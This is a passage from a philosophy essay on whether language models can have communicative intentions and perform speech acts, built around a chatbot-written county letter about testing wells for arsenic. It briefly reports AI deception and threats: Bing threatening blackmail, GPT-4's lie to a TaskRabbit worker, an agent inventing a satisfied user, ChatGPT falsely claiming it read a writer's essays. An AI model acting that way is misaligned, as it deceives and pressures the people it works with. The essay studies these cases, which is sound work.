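Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that no score on such tests could show what it seems to. Unlike Hattiangadi and Schoubye, he takes no position on whether language models have intentions. He denies only that they can have intentions about anyone's mental states. His argument runs as follows:

1. No system can learn causal relations from non-causal statistical data alone, and standard language models have nothing else to learn from.
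2. Theory of mind is a causal theory. It consists of claims such as "belief and desire combine to cause action".
3. Language models therefore have no theory of mind, and no concept of belief or intention.
4. Speech acts require reflexive intentions, and so require thoughts about mental states.
5. Language models therefore can't perform speech acts, and their words have no speaker meaning.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing that something has happened from making it happen. Tiehen illustrates this with church records from Murcia, in Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that drought explains this, since people pray during droughts and droughts there tend to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, where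 $do(\cdot)$ marks an intervention,

$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{prayer}) > P(\text{rain}) \quad\text{does not imply}\quad P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{prayer})) > P(\text{rain}).$$

We can't tell from the records alone whether prayer brings rain or drought brings both. In Pearl's view, a learner must start with some causal assumptions, and standard deep learning models start with none.

To connect theory of mind with speech acts, Tiehen gives an analysis of assertion based on P. F. Strawson's. Someone asserts that it is raining by

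1. uttering a sentence that conventionally means that it is raining,
2. with the intention
3. of causing
4. a belief in an addressee
5. through the addressee's recognition of this very intention.

Tiehen grants that a language model can do the first part. He is willing to replace the intention in the second part with an objective, as Mitchell Green and Jan Michel have proposed, so that nobody can dismiss his case as a dispute over the word "intention". The third part excludes models if they have no grasp of causes, but he could drop that part, since some philosophers say that a speaker aims to give the addressee a reason and not to cause a belief. His case depends on the last two parts, because a system without the concept of belief can't aim at a belief, let alone at someone's recognition of that aim.

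Tiehen imagines a church in Murcia using a chatbot to answer prayer requests. He thinks that even if the chatbot wrote "Please God, make it rain" exactly when a human employee would, it wouldn't be praying, because it has no idea that anyone might understand the words and respond to them. His argument implies that the chatbot that wrote the well letter neither told residents about arsenic nor urged them to book.

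### Can a model learn about causes from text?

Pearl's point is sound for a learner that has only a table of rainy days and prayers, but a language model learns about Murcia from text. Its training data may include the economists' explanation that drought is the common cause. Text is also full of other causal claims and of reports on what happened when somebody intervened, such as the results of drug trials. Pearl sums up his view with Nancy Cartwright's saying "No causes in, no causes out", but text like this gives a model a great deal of causal information to learn from.

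Tiehen acknowledges that researchers such as Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about models' causal reasoning. He could reply that a model learns only how words like "because" go together with other words, and he mentions Zečević and colleagues, who call language models "causal parrots". That may be true of some models, but it is a different claim from Pearl's. It concerns whether the model understands causal statements, which a proof about what can be inferred from tables of data can't settle. Researchers could test it by describing an invented machine, giving a model some observations of it, and asking what would happen if someone forced one part to move. A model that had only memorised causal phrases should do badly on this test, because nobody has written about the machine.

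Many chatbots also learn by acting. When developers train a model on ratings of its own replies, the software draws each reply from the probabilities that the model assigns given the prompt. Nothing hidden about the rater can influence the choice among possible replies, except through the prompt. So in these data,

$$P(\text{approval} \mid \text{reply}, \text{prompt}) = P(\text{approval} \mid do(\text{reply}), \text{prompt}).$$

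The random draw works like the coin toss in a medical trial, which ensures that the patients who got the drug weren't already healthier than the others. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, for example, the ratings measured how the chatbot's own words affected its simulated users.

Tiehen says in a footnote that robot arms wouldn't be enough to give a model causal understanding. Pearl thinks that most animals learn only associations, even though they act, and Tiehen considers this possible but not obvious. A chatbot trained by acting might likewise learn only habits that get rewarded. But the first premise of Tiehen's argument is that models can't learn causal relations because their data lack the necessary information, and that premise is false for models trained on the results of their own replies. Experiments are needed to find out whether these models do learn causal relations,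 so the argument loses the generality that made it interesting.

The second premise is also open to doubt. Tiehen mentions mental simulation as a rival to the causal-theory view. On this rival view, we understand other people by using our own minds to imitate theirs. Tiehen sets simulation aside and asks what would follow if it were false. But a system trained to continue anybody's text is a natural candidate for simulation. It might work out how a resident would take the sentence about arsenic by generating the resident's likely reply, without any theory of how beliefs cause actions.

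### Lies, threats and pleas

To explain why models pass false-belief tests, Tiehen proposes that they learn how words for mental states are used. In "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as visible as the word "crying", so a model can learn how the two go together without inferring anything hidden. A child watching Joanna, however, can see that she is crying but has to infer that she is in pain.

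This plausibly explains some successes, including those that disappear when the bag is transparent. But it doesn't show that networks trained on sequences can learn only what appears in them. The Othello model learned to represent the colours of squares, which its training data never stated. In another of Garg's experiments, small networks learned to estimate how much the true results of a set of studies varied, a quantity that was never in their input. Neither the colours nor the variation is a mental state, but both were hidden from the networks much as Joanna's pain is hidden from the child.

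Tiehen also proposes a behavioural test. He argues that theory of mind is so useful that a model which had it should use it constantly, to threaten, plead, lie or offer information in exchange for what it wants. He finds little sign of this. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar in 2023 that it could blackmail and ruin him, but did nothing further. Tiehen is also unpersuaded by GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker. He says regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would be much stronger evidence than any benchmark.

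The agent that invented a satisfied user to win over a software maintainer did behave in this way, and unlike Bing it kept going when it met resistance. One incident doesn't show regular lying, and the agent's makers had trained it on a lot of human deceit. Still, Tiehen's observation that such evidence is "very underwhelming" was easier to accept before such systems existed. The test is also unfair to a system with few goals. If Frankish is right that a chatbot only wants to play the chat game, it has no reason to threaten people, however well it understands them.

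Lies and threats also provide different evidence. A threat or a plea fails unless the recipient recognises it as one, whereas a lie like the fake user has to go unrecognised. If an agent threatened somebody, noticed that they took it as a joke, and made the threat plainer, that would be direct evidence about the fifth part of Tiehen's analysis.

### Whether people meet the standard

Tiehen admits that if models had the theory of mind of a six-year-old, this would be more than enough to refute him, since six-year-olds "obviously say things". Three-year-olds say things too, but they have notorious trouble with false beliefs, which Josef Perner, Susan Leekam and Heinz Wimmer attributed in 1987 to a missing concept. If three-year-olds do lack the concept of belief, and telling someone something requires it, then a three-year-old doesn't tell her parents anything when she says the dog has been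 sick.

It is also hard to explain how children learn to talk if communicating requires thoughts about other people's thoughts about one's own thoughts. Children would need such thoughts before they had much language, but some researchers believe children acquire them with the help of language.

The philosopher Nuhu Osman Attah uses considerations of this kind to defend language models against the claim that they lack communicative intentions. He says this claim relies on strong Gricean assumptions about what competence in a language requires, and that these assumptions are now known to be empirically untenable. If we give them up and compare how humans and models work, he argues, we have no good reason to suppose that models lack communicative intentions. He concludes that such intentions can't be what distinguishes human minds from language models.

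The first half of this is more convincing than the second. If people can talk competently without elaborate reflexive intentions, then lacking them wouldn't show that a model is incompetent. Galen Strawson goes further in *Language without communication intention* (2018), arguing that a language could flourish in a community where nobody ever intends to communicate. But neither claim shows that a language model has communicative intentions. We may know that people have simpler communicative intentions from what they do when others misunderstand them, and we would have to find something comparable in models. Attah is right that the burden of proof isn't only on those who think models have such intentions.

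Defenders of Grice have a good answer to the argument from children: the intentions may be implicit. A three-year-old who tells her mother that the dog has been sick presumably doesn't think "I intend her to recognise that I intend her to believe this", but she might still have that intention in the sense that her behaviour is organised around it. She makes sure her mother is listening, and is annoyed if her mother laughs and thinks it is a game. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* notes that some psychologists also think children under two can pass false-belief tests that don't depend on complicated language. Others think only the verbal tests are good evidence. Moore's minimal account also allows young children to have communicative intentions, by reducing what those intentions have to contain.

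This defence makes it harder to exclude language models. If a child's intention can consist in how her behaviour is organised, it isn't enough to say that a model has no explicit theory of belief. Tiehen could reply that the child's behaviour depends on a causal understanding of other people, even if she can't express it, while the model's depends on word statistics. That would be a real difference, but the argument from Pearl no longer establishes it, so he would have to show it by studying how particular models produce their behaviour. Someone who argues that models have implicit intentions would have to study this too, because an implicit intention explains nothing if "implicit" means only that the output looks intended.

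### When being understood and getting results come apart

A writer who wants to affect readers usually also has a reason to want them to understand, so both aims lead to the same text. To tell the aims apart, an experimenter needs cases where one succeeds without the other. For example, an agent could send residents a letter asking them to book a test, then learn from their replies how they understood it and whether they booked.

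| What the agent learns | If it wants only bookings | If it wants only to be understood |
|---|---|---|
| The resident understood and booked | It stops | It stops |
| The resident misunderstood and booked | It stops | It explains |
| The resident understood and refused | It tries another argument | It stops |
| The resident misunderstood and did not book | It tries whatever might work | It explains |

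The second row is the most useful. The agent might head the letter "Final notice", and many residents might book because they think the law requires it. If the agent wants only bookings, it should keep the heading. If it wants residents to recognise that the county is asking them to book, it should change the heading, even though fewer people will then book.

A chatbot might also drop the heading simply because its developers trained it not to mislead people. Giving up an effective but misleading phrase would then show honesty, or a habit of avoiding certain phrases, rather than a wish to be understood. A better experiment would use a misunderstanding that leaves nobody with a false belief about wells or the law. For instance, the agent writes "You can book until the end of June" as a request. Residents take it as information about office hours, which is also true, and book at the same rate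 as before. The agent then has no need to correct the sentence for the sake of honesty or bookings. If it still changed the sentence to "Please book by the end of June" in its next letter, and made similar changes in many different cases of this kind, the best explanation might be that it wanted residents to see that it was making a request.

The agent's instructions would have to leave open whether to make requests explicit, because a developer could tell it to do so every time. The agent could also have learned from human letters that clear requests are good style. To check this, the experimenters could give it readers who reliably take "You can book until the end of June" as a request and "Please book" as a courtesy. An agent following a rule of style would still write "Please book", whereas one that wanted these readers to recognise its request would write "You can book until the end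 of June".

Kwon's method could provide the internal evidence. Researchers could train a probe to predict, from an agent's state as it writes, whether it expects the reader to take the next sentence as a request or as information. They could then alter that state. If the agent rephrased the sentence only when the altered state represented the reader as missing the request, the agent's expectation about whether the reader would recognize the request would be affecting how it wrote. If the altered state represented the reader as unwilling to book, the agent should offer a new argument instead.

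## Informing and asserting without a communicative intention

Even if researchers ran all these experiments and found no chatbot that cared whether its readers understood it, the resident would still have learned from the well letter that arsenic has no taste. She learned it by reading what looked exactly like an English sentence. Philosophers disagree about whether it was one, and about whether anything could have told her about arsenic without intending to.

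### Words that nobody meant

Literary critics debated this long before chatbots existed. In *Against Theory* (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine a walker who finds a stanza of a Wordsworth poem in the sand. A wave then washes up and leaves the second stanza below the first. The walker might decide that the sea is alive, that Wordsworth is haunting the beach, or that the marks are an accident. Knapp and Michaels argue that if the marks are an accident, they only look like words. On their view, a text means what its author intended, so marks without an author have no meaning.

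Then a submarine surfaces offshore, and people in lab coats climb out, delighted that their experiment has worked. The marks haven't changed, but the walker again has a reason to read them as a poem. Knapp and Michaels say that whether a computer can speak likewise depends on whether it can have intentions, and that a theory of meaning can't tell us whether it can.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) discusses an ant whose track on a beach happens to spell a sentence about Nero. The ant has not used the sentence meaningfully. A chatbot's output, however, depends on a language that people already speak, and Grindrod thinks this can make its words meaningful even if the chatbot has no mental states.

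Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, uses one of Austin's distinctions to reach a similar conclusion. A phatic act is the act of uttering words as words of a certain vocabulary that fit a certain grammar, and it doesn't require understanding them. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means the dog barks, provided he knew some of its grammar, such as that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. His words would still have their usual meaning, and he could say something true without knowing what he had said. Dust that settled in the same shape would not form words, because Swahili grammar had no part in putting it there. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their ordinary meanings.

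One can doubt that a chatbot performs acts of any kind, but the argument depends mainly on its output being sensitive to the rules of English. This sensitivity distinguishes the chatbot from a wave that happens to form words in the sand, with no need to appeal to intentions. English didn't affect where the water moved the sand, but the chatbot would have written a different letter if English put its verbs last.

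### Which bat, and which boot

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a connection with English isn't enough to determine what has been said, because the same English sentence can be used to say different things. When Sita mistakes a cricket bat in the window for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there, everyone around her naturally takes her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye still count her statement as false. They conclude that her intention, rather than the most natural interpretation, determines what she has said.

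Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", we would normally take "she" to be Maya. If we know that Sita can't see far without her glasses, we may take "she" to be Sita. The sentence could also mean that Maya was wearing Sita's glasses. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who measures 130 centimetres if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age, but false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if a language model produced such a sentence with no relevant intention, there would be no fact about what it had said.

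They also give a more general argument, to cover the many sentences that seem to have only one reading. Marks on paper mean nothing by themselves, and people could have used the same marks for different things. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. They say we need Sita's intention to determine which variety she is speaking. If that is right, every sentence needs an intention behind it, including the one about arsenic.

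They accept one limit on this. Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to think they could recognise what she meant. So what she can intend depends partly on what her audience could work out.

This makes the argument less of a problem for the well letter. "A test takes ten minutes" could be about a school exam in another context, but not in a letter about wells from the county health office. A resident who took it that way would have misread it, even if nobody had intended anything by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could point to the cricket bat example to show that the obvious reading can be wrong. But in that example, Sita's belief about the mammal conflicts with the obvious reading. If nothing intended another reading of the letter, it is hard to see what would make the obvious one wrong.

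### An inconsistent trio

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the first claim, but try to explain why the output still seems meaningful and can give people true beliefs. Mallory (2023) does the same in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, and thinks we only pretend that the output means something. Stone and Stojnić give up the second claim, and Cappelen and Dever give up the third.

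Their case for the first claim comes from complaints about chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading "every word" and praised lines she had not written, but it hadn't retrieved her essays. Stone and Stojnić point out that we can call its assurance false only if the words had their ordinary meaning. A sceptic could say instead that Guinzburg was disposed to interpret the text as a false claim, but they find this cumbersome and worry that the same reasoning would make the meaning of human speech an illusion too.

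Against the second claim, Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who types "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child and sends it to a nurse by mistake. The nurse tests a patient at four. The doctor did not intend to tell the nurse anything, but the nurse can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. In another case, the doctor points to a room and says "She should receive her medication in two hours", unaware that the patients have swapped rooms and that his watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse follows his words exactly and gives the medication to the wrong patient at the wrong time. Stone and Stojnić hold that in both cases the nurse is right about what the words mean, though the doctor had something else in mind.

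These cases show that words can mean something their speaker didn't intend, but in each the doctor intended something. He wrote the message to remind his child of a test, and a defender of the second claim could say that this intention made it meaningful English before it reached the wrong phone. If the third claim is true, a chatbot has no such intention.

Slips of the tongue come closer to what Stone and Stojnić need. Someone who says "tennis bat" when she means "tennis racket" has used the word "bat" without intending to. According to the psychological models they cite, a concept activates several related entries in a speaker's mental dictionary, and sometimes the wrong entry leads her to say the wrong word. On their view, which word she has used depends on the entry that shaped her utterance and on the history that connects it to the word's first use. "Racket" in tennis, for example,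 goes back through French to Arabic, while "racket" meaning a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. They think a language model's internal states could play the same part as the entries. The speaker who says "tennis bat" still intends to say something, but that intention doesn't make her word "bat" rather than "racket".

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen also appeal to a word's history in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt one of their examples, in which Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, but when Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she still says something about Peano, because she got his name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model gets the name in the same way, from text with a history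 of meaningful use.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a case from Saul Kripke. Someone hears the name "Napoleon" from people who use it for the emperor, likes it and gives it to a pet aardvark. When the aardvark's owner uses the name, it refers to the aardvark. On Kripke's view, we borrow a name's reference only if we intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that any such intention need be little more than a general intention to take part in a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that a model couldn't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention couldn't settle which sort of bat somebody is talking about.

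The aardvark example is weaker evidence than the bat example, because the aardvark's owner has given the name a new use, and where nobody has done that, the old use may continue. But the training text contains both words spelled "bat", so a history of use can't by itself determine which one a model has produced. Stone and Stojnić's account could determine this if the internal states behind the output connect it with one word's history and not the other's. Where there is no such state, an isolated sentence containing "bat" may have no definite meaning, but that is no reason to think a whole letter about arsenic is meaningless.

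It therefore seems best to give up the second claim. This also removes a tempting argument that chatbots must have communicative intentions because their output is meaningful. If words can have their ordinary meaning without such an intention, meaningful output doesn't show that a chatbot meant anything. Green criticises Bender and colleagues for inferring that a text has no linguistic meaning because it lacks communicative intent, and inferring the intent from the meaning would be just as mistaken.

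### Assertion as a function with a penalty attached

A sentence can be meaningful without being an assertion, as when an actor speaks a line. On Grice's account, this is because the actor does not intend to produce a belief in the audience. Other philosophers explain the difference by the sentence's function, or by the rules that apply to whoever produces it.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that anything capable of assertion must meet two conditions. Its outputs must have descriptive functions, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative. Those who interact with it must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A base model fails the first condition, since its output is at most supposed to be a likely continuation of a text. Models fine-tuned for "groundedness" or "correctness" may meet the first condition,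 but they fail the second.

The first condition doesn't require an intention. A model trained to bring in bookings could have that function without aiming at bookings, and a model tuned for accuracy could have the function of producing true sentences without trying to tell anyone anything. It is less clear that the well letter meets the condition. If training selected the chatbot's persuasive letters mainly because they pleased the people who asked for them, the sentence about the ten minutes may be there to please the official, whether or not it is true.

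According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, the second condition requires that others keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and human ratings during fine-tuning may make it sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They suggest that a system would probably need to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its environment, to have interests.

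They illustrate the point with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its users' low opinion of it, but it seems wrong to say that the users have punished it or that it asserts the temperature.

The thermometer also can't explain a reading or take one back, which may be why we are reluctant to call it an asserter. Suppose a system could do both but had nothing to lose. Sanctions make people careful, but training might make such a system more careful than most people are out of concern for their reputation. Sanctions also let people who have been misled hold the speaker to account, however. A resident who relied on a false sentence in the letter could complain to the county, but punishing the chatbot would be pointless.

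An agent that needs a software maintainer to trust it does worse at its task when he stops trusting it. If caring about the outcome is enough for an interest, the interests condition also requires us to decide whether the agent cares. That is close to asking whether it has aims, a question that a theory based on norms might have seemed to avoid. Butlin and Viebahn don't require the speaker to have an intention directed at the audience's beliefs, but they still require a good deal of the speaker.

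### Partial assertion

Williams and Bayne think chatbots are neither full asserters nor mere instruments. They first give reasons to say that chatbots do assert. They note that some output has a descriptive function, and that chatbots seem to do different things with different texts. Users complain when a chatbot makes up facts in answer to a question, but not when it does so in a short story they asked for. Users who complain are assuming that the chatbot presented its answer as fact.

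Philosophers who understand assertion as commitment expect a speaker to defend what she has said, explain her reasons, avoid contradicting herself, and take the claim back if it turns out to be unsupported. Advanced chatbots do all this in conversation, though imperfectly. A resident who doubts the well letter's sentence about arsenic can't get such a response, because she can't put her objection to the chatbot that wrote it.

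Williams and Bayne weigh these considerations against the objections that chatbots don't understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, can't track what their audience thinks and don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. They reply that each of these capacities comes in degrees. If a toddler answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today, it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, because she may only partly grasp the words and norms involved. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and propose that chatbots do something similar.

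Williams and Bayne cite Marks and Tegmark on belief, who found patterns in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked whether statements were true. Altering the activity made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. On intention, they cite Todd and colleagues' work on "function vectors", internal states that represent a task such as translating into Spanish. Researchers could start or interrupt the task by changing these states. Williams and Bayne say only that such states may do part of what intentions do. The states would count towards an intention to perform a task, but a model could translate a warning without intending to warn anyone.

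Green and Jan Michel object that speech acts don't come in degrees, since someone either promises or doesn't. Williams and Bayne's example of a toddler is a good answer, because it would be strange if a child became able to assert things on one particular day. But their comparison of the toddler with chatbots is less helpful. The toddler has few words and probably wants to share her day at the zoo, whereas a chatbot can defend a claim at length and may not want anything. Williams and Bayne acknowledge that the two have different strengths, and don't claim that chatbots are closer to asserting. Still, the prefix "proto" suggests an early stage of the ordinary human capacity, and a chatbot with a different set of abilities may not be developing toward that capacity.

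### What a message puts on the record

The question has practical consequences for work email. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, asks whether someone who receives an emailed promise, order or job offer has been promised, ordered or offered anything, now that a language model may have written it. We could recognise only acts whose authors we know to be human, but then we could no longer rely on such emails. Recognising the others too would mean revising the theory that speech acts require a speaker's intention. Defining the acts by uptake doesn't avoid the problem, because theorists usually explain uptake as the hearer's recognition of the speaker's intention.

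Cousens recommends revising the theory so that a message's force comes from what it contributes to the "conversational score". The term comes from David Lewis, who compared conversation to a game whose running score includes what the participants take for granted and what they are permitted to do. For example, an email would count as a job offer because it puts the applicant in a position to accept, whatever its author had in mind. This could mean that people sometimes perform speech acts unintentionally too, as Strawson's bridge player did when he let slip "redouble".

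The proposal works well for "the county pays for it". If the laboratory billed a resident, she could show the official the letter, and he could hardly refuse to pay on the grounds that nobody at the county had read the second paragraph. The sentence put a commitment on the record even though nobody intended to make one.

But a record needs rules about who can add to it. If a prankster sent the same letter on forged county notepaper, the resident would react in the same way, but the county would owe her nothing. Cousens's account can accommodate this if it requires some authority behind the message, such as the official's decision to send it. The account then explains how a chatbot's text can bind the county, but gives no reason to think the chatbot itself has promised anything.

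### Organisms, respect and remorse

Reto Gubelmann raises a more basic objection in *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)* (2024). He calls his argument Kantian and pragmatist. The pragmatist part is that using language, apart from some niche uses, means acting, which he says requires intentions. The Kantian part is the contrast between organisms, which maintain and organise themselves, and mechanisms such as watches, whose purposes come from outside. Gubelmann argues that only autonomous organisms can have intentions, and that language models are mechanisms. He includes "for now" in the title because he thinks these models have taken a first step towards organising themselves.

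Gubelmann agrees with Butlin and Viebahn that language models lack interests of their own. This may explain why punishing a chatbot is pointless. It is harder to see why a system must maintain itself to intend anything. Self-maintenance isn't enough for intention, since an oak maintains itself and intends nothing. If an agent didn't maintain itself but its plans guided it as Bratman's theory requires, Gubelmann would have to explain why it still lacked an intention.

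Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that assertion requires respect for the hearer. He focuses on how people typically pass on knowledge, by giving their word in a cooperative exchange. A cooperative speaker has what he calls discursive respect, which means she takes account of what the other person wants from the conversation and acts accordingly, usually by trying to be relevant, informative and truthful.

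Almotahari argues that someone who receives this kind of respect in a joint activity ought to return it, and that someone who doesn't is taking advantage of the other's efforts. You owe a person an explanation or an apology if you walk away while they are mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is replying. He infers that the chatbot had no respect for you, since you would otherwise have had to return it. Current chatbots therefore can't cooperate or assert. They may still give us knowledge, but perhaps in the way a reliable clock does.

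The tab example is convincing about what we owe chatbots, but it doesn't show what they are like as speakers. Almotahari suggests that we owe them no respect because a snub can't harm them by making them feel small. A system that can't be hurt might still be disposed to get things right for its users. He would deny that this disposition amounts to respect, because respect in a joint activity creates a duty to return it. But the speaker's care to get things right seems to be what helps the hearer gain knowledge, and it isn't clear why that should depend on whether anyone can insult the speaker.

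He also uses "assertion" in a technical sense that excludes very young children, although he accepts that they can transmit knowledge in another way. So even if his argument works, a chatbot might still tell people things the way a three-year-old does. The argument is especially hard to apply to mass mailings, because a resident who stops reading the well letter halfway through owes nobody an apology, even if the official wrote it carefully.

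Apologies are harder for a chatbot to make than assertions. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) describe telling Microsoft Copilot that a wrong answer it gave a few days earlier had cost them $130. It replied that it was really sorry and that their trust was important to it. They had not told it what the question was, so it could not have known whether it had made a mistake. They compare its reply to a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold.

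At the other extreme is the categorical apology, the philosopher Nick Smith's term for one that acknowledges the facts, accepts responsibility, expresses real regret and commits the person to doing better. Few human apologies meet this standard. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can't make even lesser genuine apologies, because an apology repairs a relationship between people who hold each other responsible. When we accept one, we assume that the apologiser is accountable and can decide to change. A chatbot may give better answers later, but this wouldn't show that it had decided to do so when it apologised. They also point out that many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next, though this is less true of systems with memory.

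They allow that it may be useful to pretend that a chatbot makes assertions, since the pretence can direct us to facts about the world. Pretending that it is sorry usually tells us only about an imaginary speaker. An apology could be informative if it were more profuse after worse mistakes and absent when there were none, but it would then function as an error report.

This argument about apologies is strong, but communicative intention is only a small part of it. A chatbot could intend a user to recognise that it was apologising and still lack remorse and any standing to accept blame. So we can't tell from apologies whether chatbots have such intentions, only that having them wouldn't be enough for every speech act.

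### What people say about machines

Ordinary people are often willing to describe machines as speakers. Markus Kneer tested this in *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. His participants were willing to say that a robot intended to deceive, and they judged that it had lied and blamed it for lying much as they did with a human. Magnus and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and others, in which people judged a robot more competent and likeable, and felt closer to it, if it apologised. People who thought about service in more practical terms responded better to compensation.

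Such results can help predict how residents would react on learning that a chatbot wrote their letter, but they are poor evidence about what the chatbot intended. If a story describes a robot that knows the truth and says something else to get its way, the robot's knowledge and purpose are part of the story. A reader who calls this robot a liar is using the word correctly, but may have no view about whether any real machine has knowledge or purposes of that kind.

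Everyday language also doesn't settle the matter. Almotahari notes that we say the printer "says" the ink is low and the thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, without crediting either with a mind like ours. Some people tell him they feel they ought to be polite to chatbots, and he compares them to players who dislike hurting animals in a video game, although they know the animals aren't real. The robot's apology in Lee's experiment could make people like the robot more whether or not it regretted anything.

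On Cousens's view, people's reactions may matter more. If a workplace treats a system's emails as orders, this may help determine what goes on the record. A survey could then be evidence about which speech acts a community recognises, though it wouldn't show whether the system meant to perform them.

### Which acts could survive

Suppose that no communicative intention lay behind the well letter, and that the official posted it without reading it. The table lists four things a letter might do and shows what could remain of each.

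| Act | What could remain | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The resident learns from the sentence that arsenic has no taste | Anyone who meant to tell her |
| Persuading | She books because the test takes only ten minutes | Anyone who openly urged her to book |
| Promising | She can hold the county to its offer to pay | Anyone who meant to bind the county |
| Addressing | "You" refers to her, and her name is on the envelope | Anyone who meant the words for her |

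Persuading is the act that can most easily happen without a communicative intention, because it is a perlocutionary effect. In Austin's example, a speaker puts a friend off a plan without trying to, and the letter could get a resident to book in the same way. This wouldn't be urging, which requires an open intention, at least on Strawson's account.

Whether a chatbot can inform someone without a communicative intention depends on what we mean by informing. If a text informs anyone who learns a fact from its words, no intention is necessary. The resident needs only a good reason to think that such letters are accurate. If informing someone means giving them one's word, it requires more, but philosophers disagree about whether the further requirement is an intention, liability to sanction or respect for the hearer. The fact that the resident learned something does not show that the chatbot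 meets any of these requirements.

A promise can hold without anyone intending to make it, as long as someone is bound by it. The county can pay for a test even if nobody there remembers offering to. But if a chatbot with no telephone and no way of starting a conversation wrote "I will ring you on Friday" on its own behalf, the resident would have nobody to hold to the promise, which would be a much bigger problem than the lack of a communicative intention.

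Addressing someone depends most directly on intention. Nobody addressed the resident unless the chatbot or the official intended her to take the letter as meant for her, even if only as one of the people in the county with a well. She can take it that way without any such intention, because "you" in a form letter can refer to each recipient by the rules of English, and software can print "Dear neighbour" above the text.

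## Whose intention the text carries

The official wanted residents to test their wells but never thought of the ten minutes. The chatbot added that detail, though it may not have wanted anything. The company that developed the chatbot has never heard of the county. If there is a communicative intention behind the letter, there are at least five candidates for who or what has it.

| Candidate | What it could intend | How specifically | What it cannot account for |
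|---|---|---|---|
| The official | That residents book tests, and see that the county is urging them to | These residents, but no particular argument | Why the letter mentions the ten minutes |
| The developer | That the chatbot give users accurate and helpful text | Any user, any subject | Why this letter concerns wells |
| The trained network | Whatever it tends towards in every conversation | As general as its training | Why it argues for testing here and would argue against it for another user |
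| The running conversation | That these residents learn about arsenic and book | As specific as the request and the draft | Any follow-up after the conversation ends |
| The assistant character | To help the official by persuading residents | As specific as the conversation allows | Why the letter is in the county's voice and not the assistant's |

People in the county office and the company have intentions, but these are too general to explain the text's details. Intentions held by the network, the conversation or the character might explain more of them, but philosophers dispute whether any of these three has intentions.

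### Network, conversation or character

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan wrote that a simple question-answering system built on a trained network has no understanding of how its answers will affect the asker's beliefs. His *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) clarified that the bare network is "completely passive", and that we can speak of behaviour only once other software repeatedly samples words from it and takes turns with a user. The same network may also be producing a letter against well testing for somebody else. Any aim it had in both cases would have to be very general, like the desire to play Frankish's chat game.

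Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He calls this entity a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Berger and Dung (2026) explain in *Mask or Mind?* that these terms apply to anything whose behaviour we can interpret as showing beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them. The conversation that produced the well letter contains the official's request and everything drafted so far, so the entity tied to it could have an intention about these particular residents.

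In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics and neglecting phenomenology, or what experience is like. That omission matters less for communicative intentions, because Grice and his successors define them without mentioning conscious experience.

Jonathan Birch thinks it is an illusion that a single speaker lasts through a conversation with a language model. He points out that a data centre in Vancouver may process one step of the conversation and another in Virginia the next, with only the written record to connect them. Keeling and Street (2026), who report his view in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, so different machines can sustain it if each continues the same pattern. They compare it to the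 Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn. This defence is hardly needed for the well letter, since the official asked once and got one reply, but it is needed for an agent that writes to residents in May and follows up in June, because the agent's intention has to last from one message to the next.

### Speaking on the county's behalf

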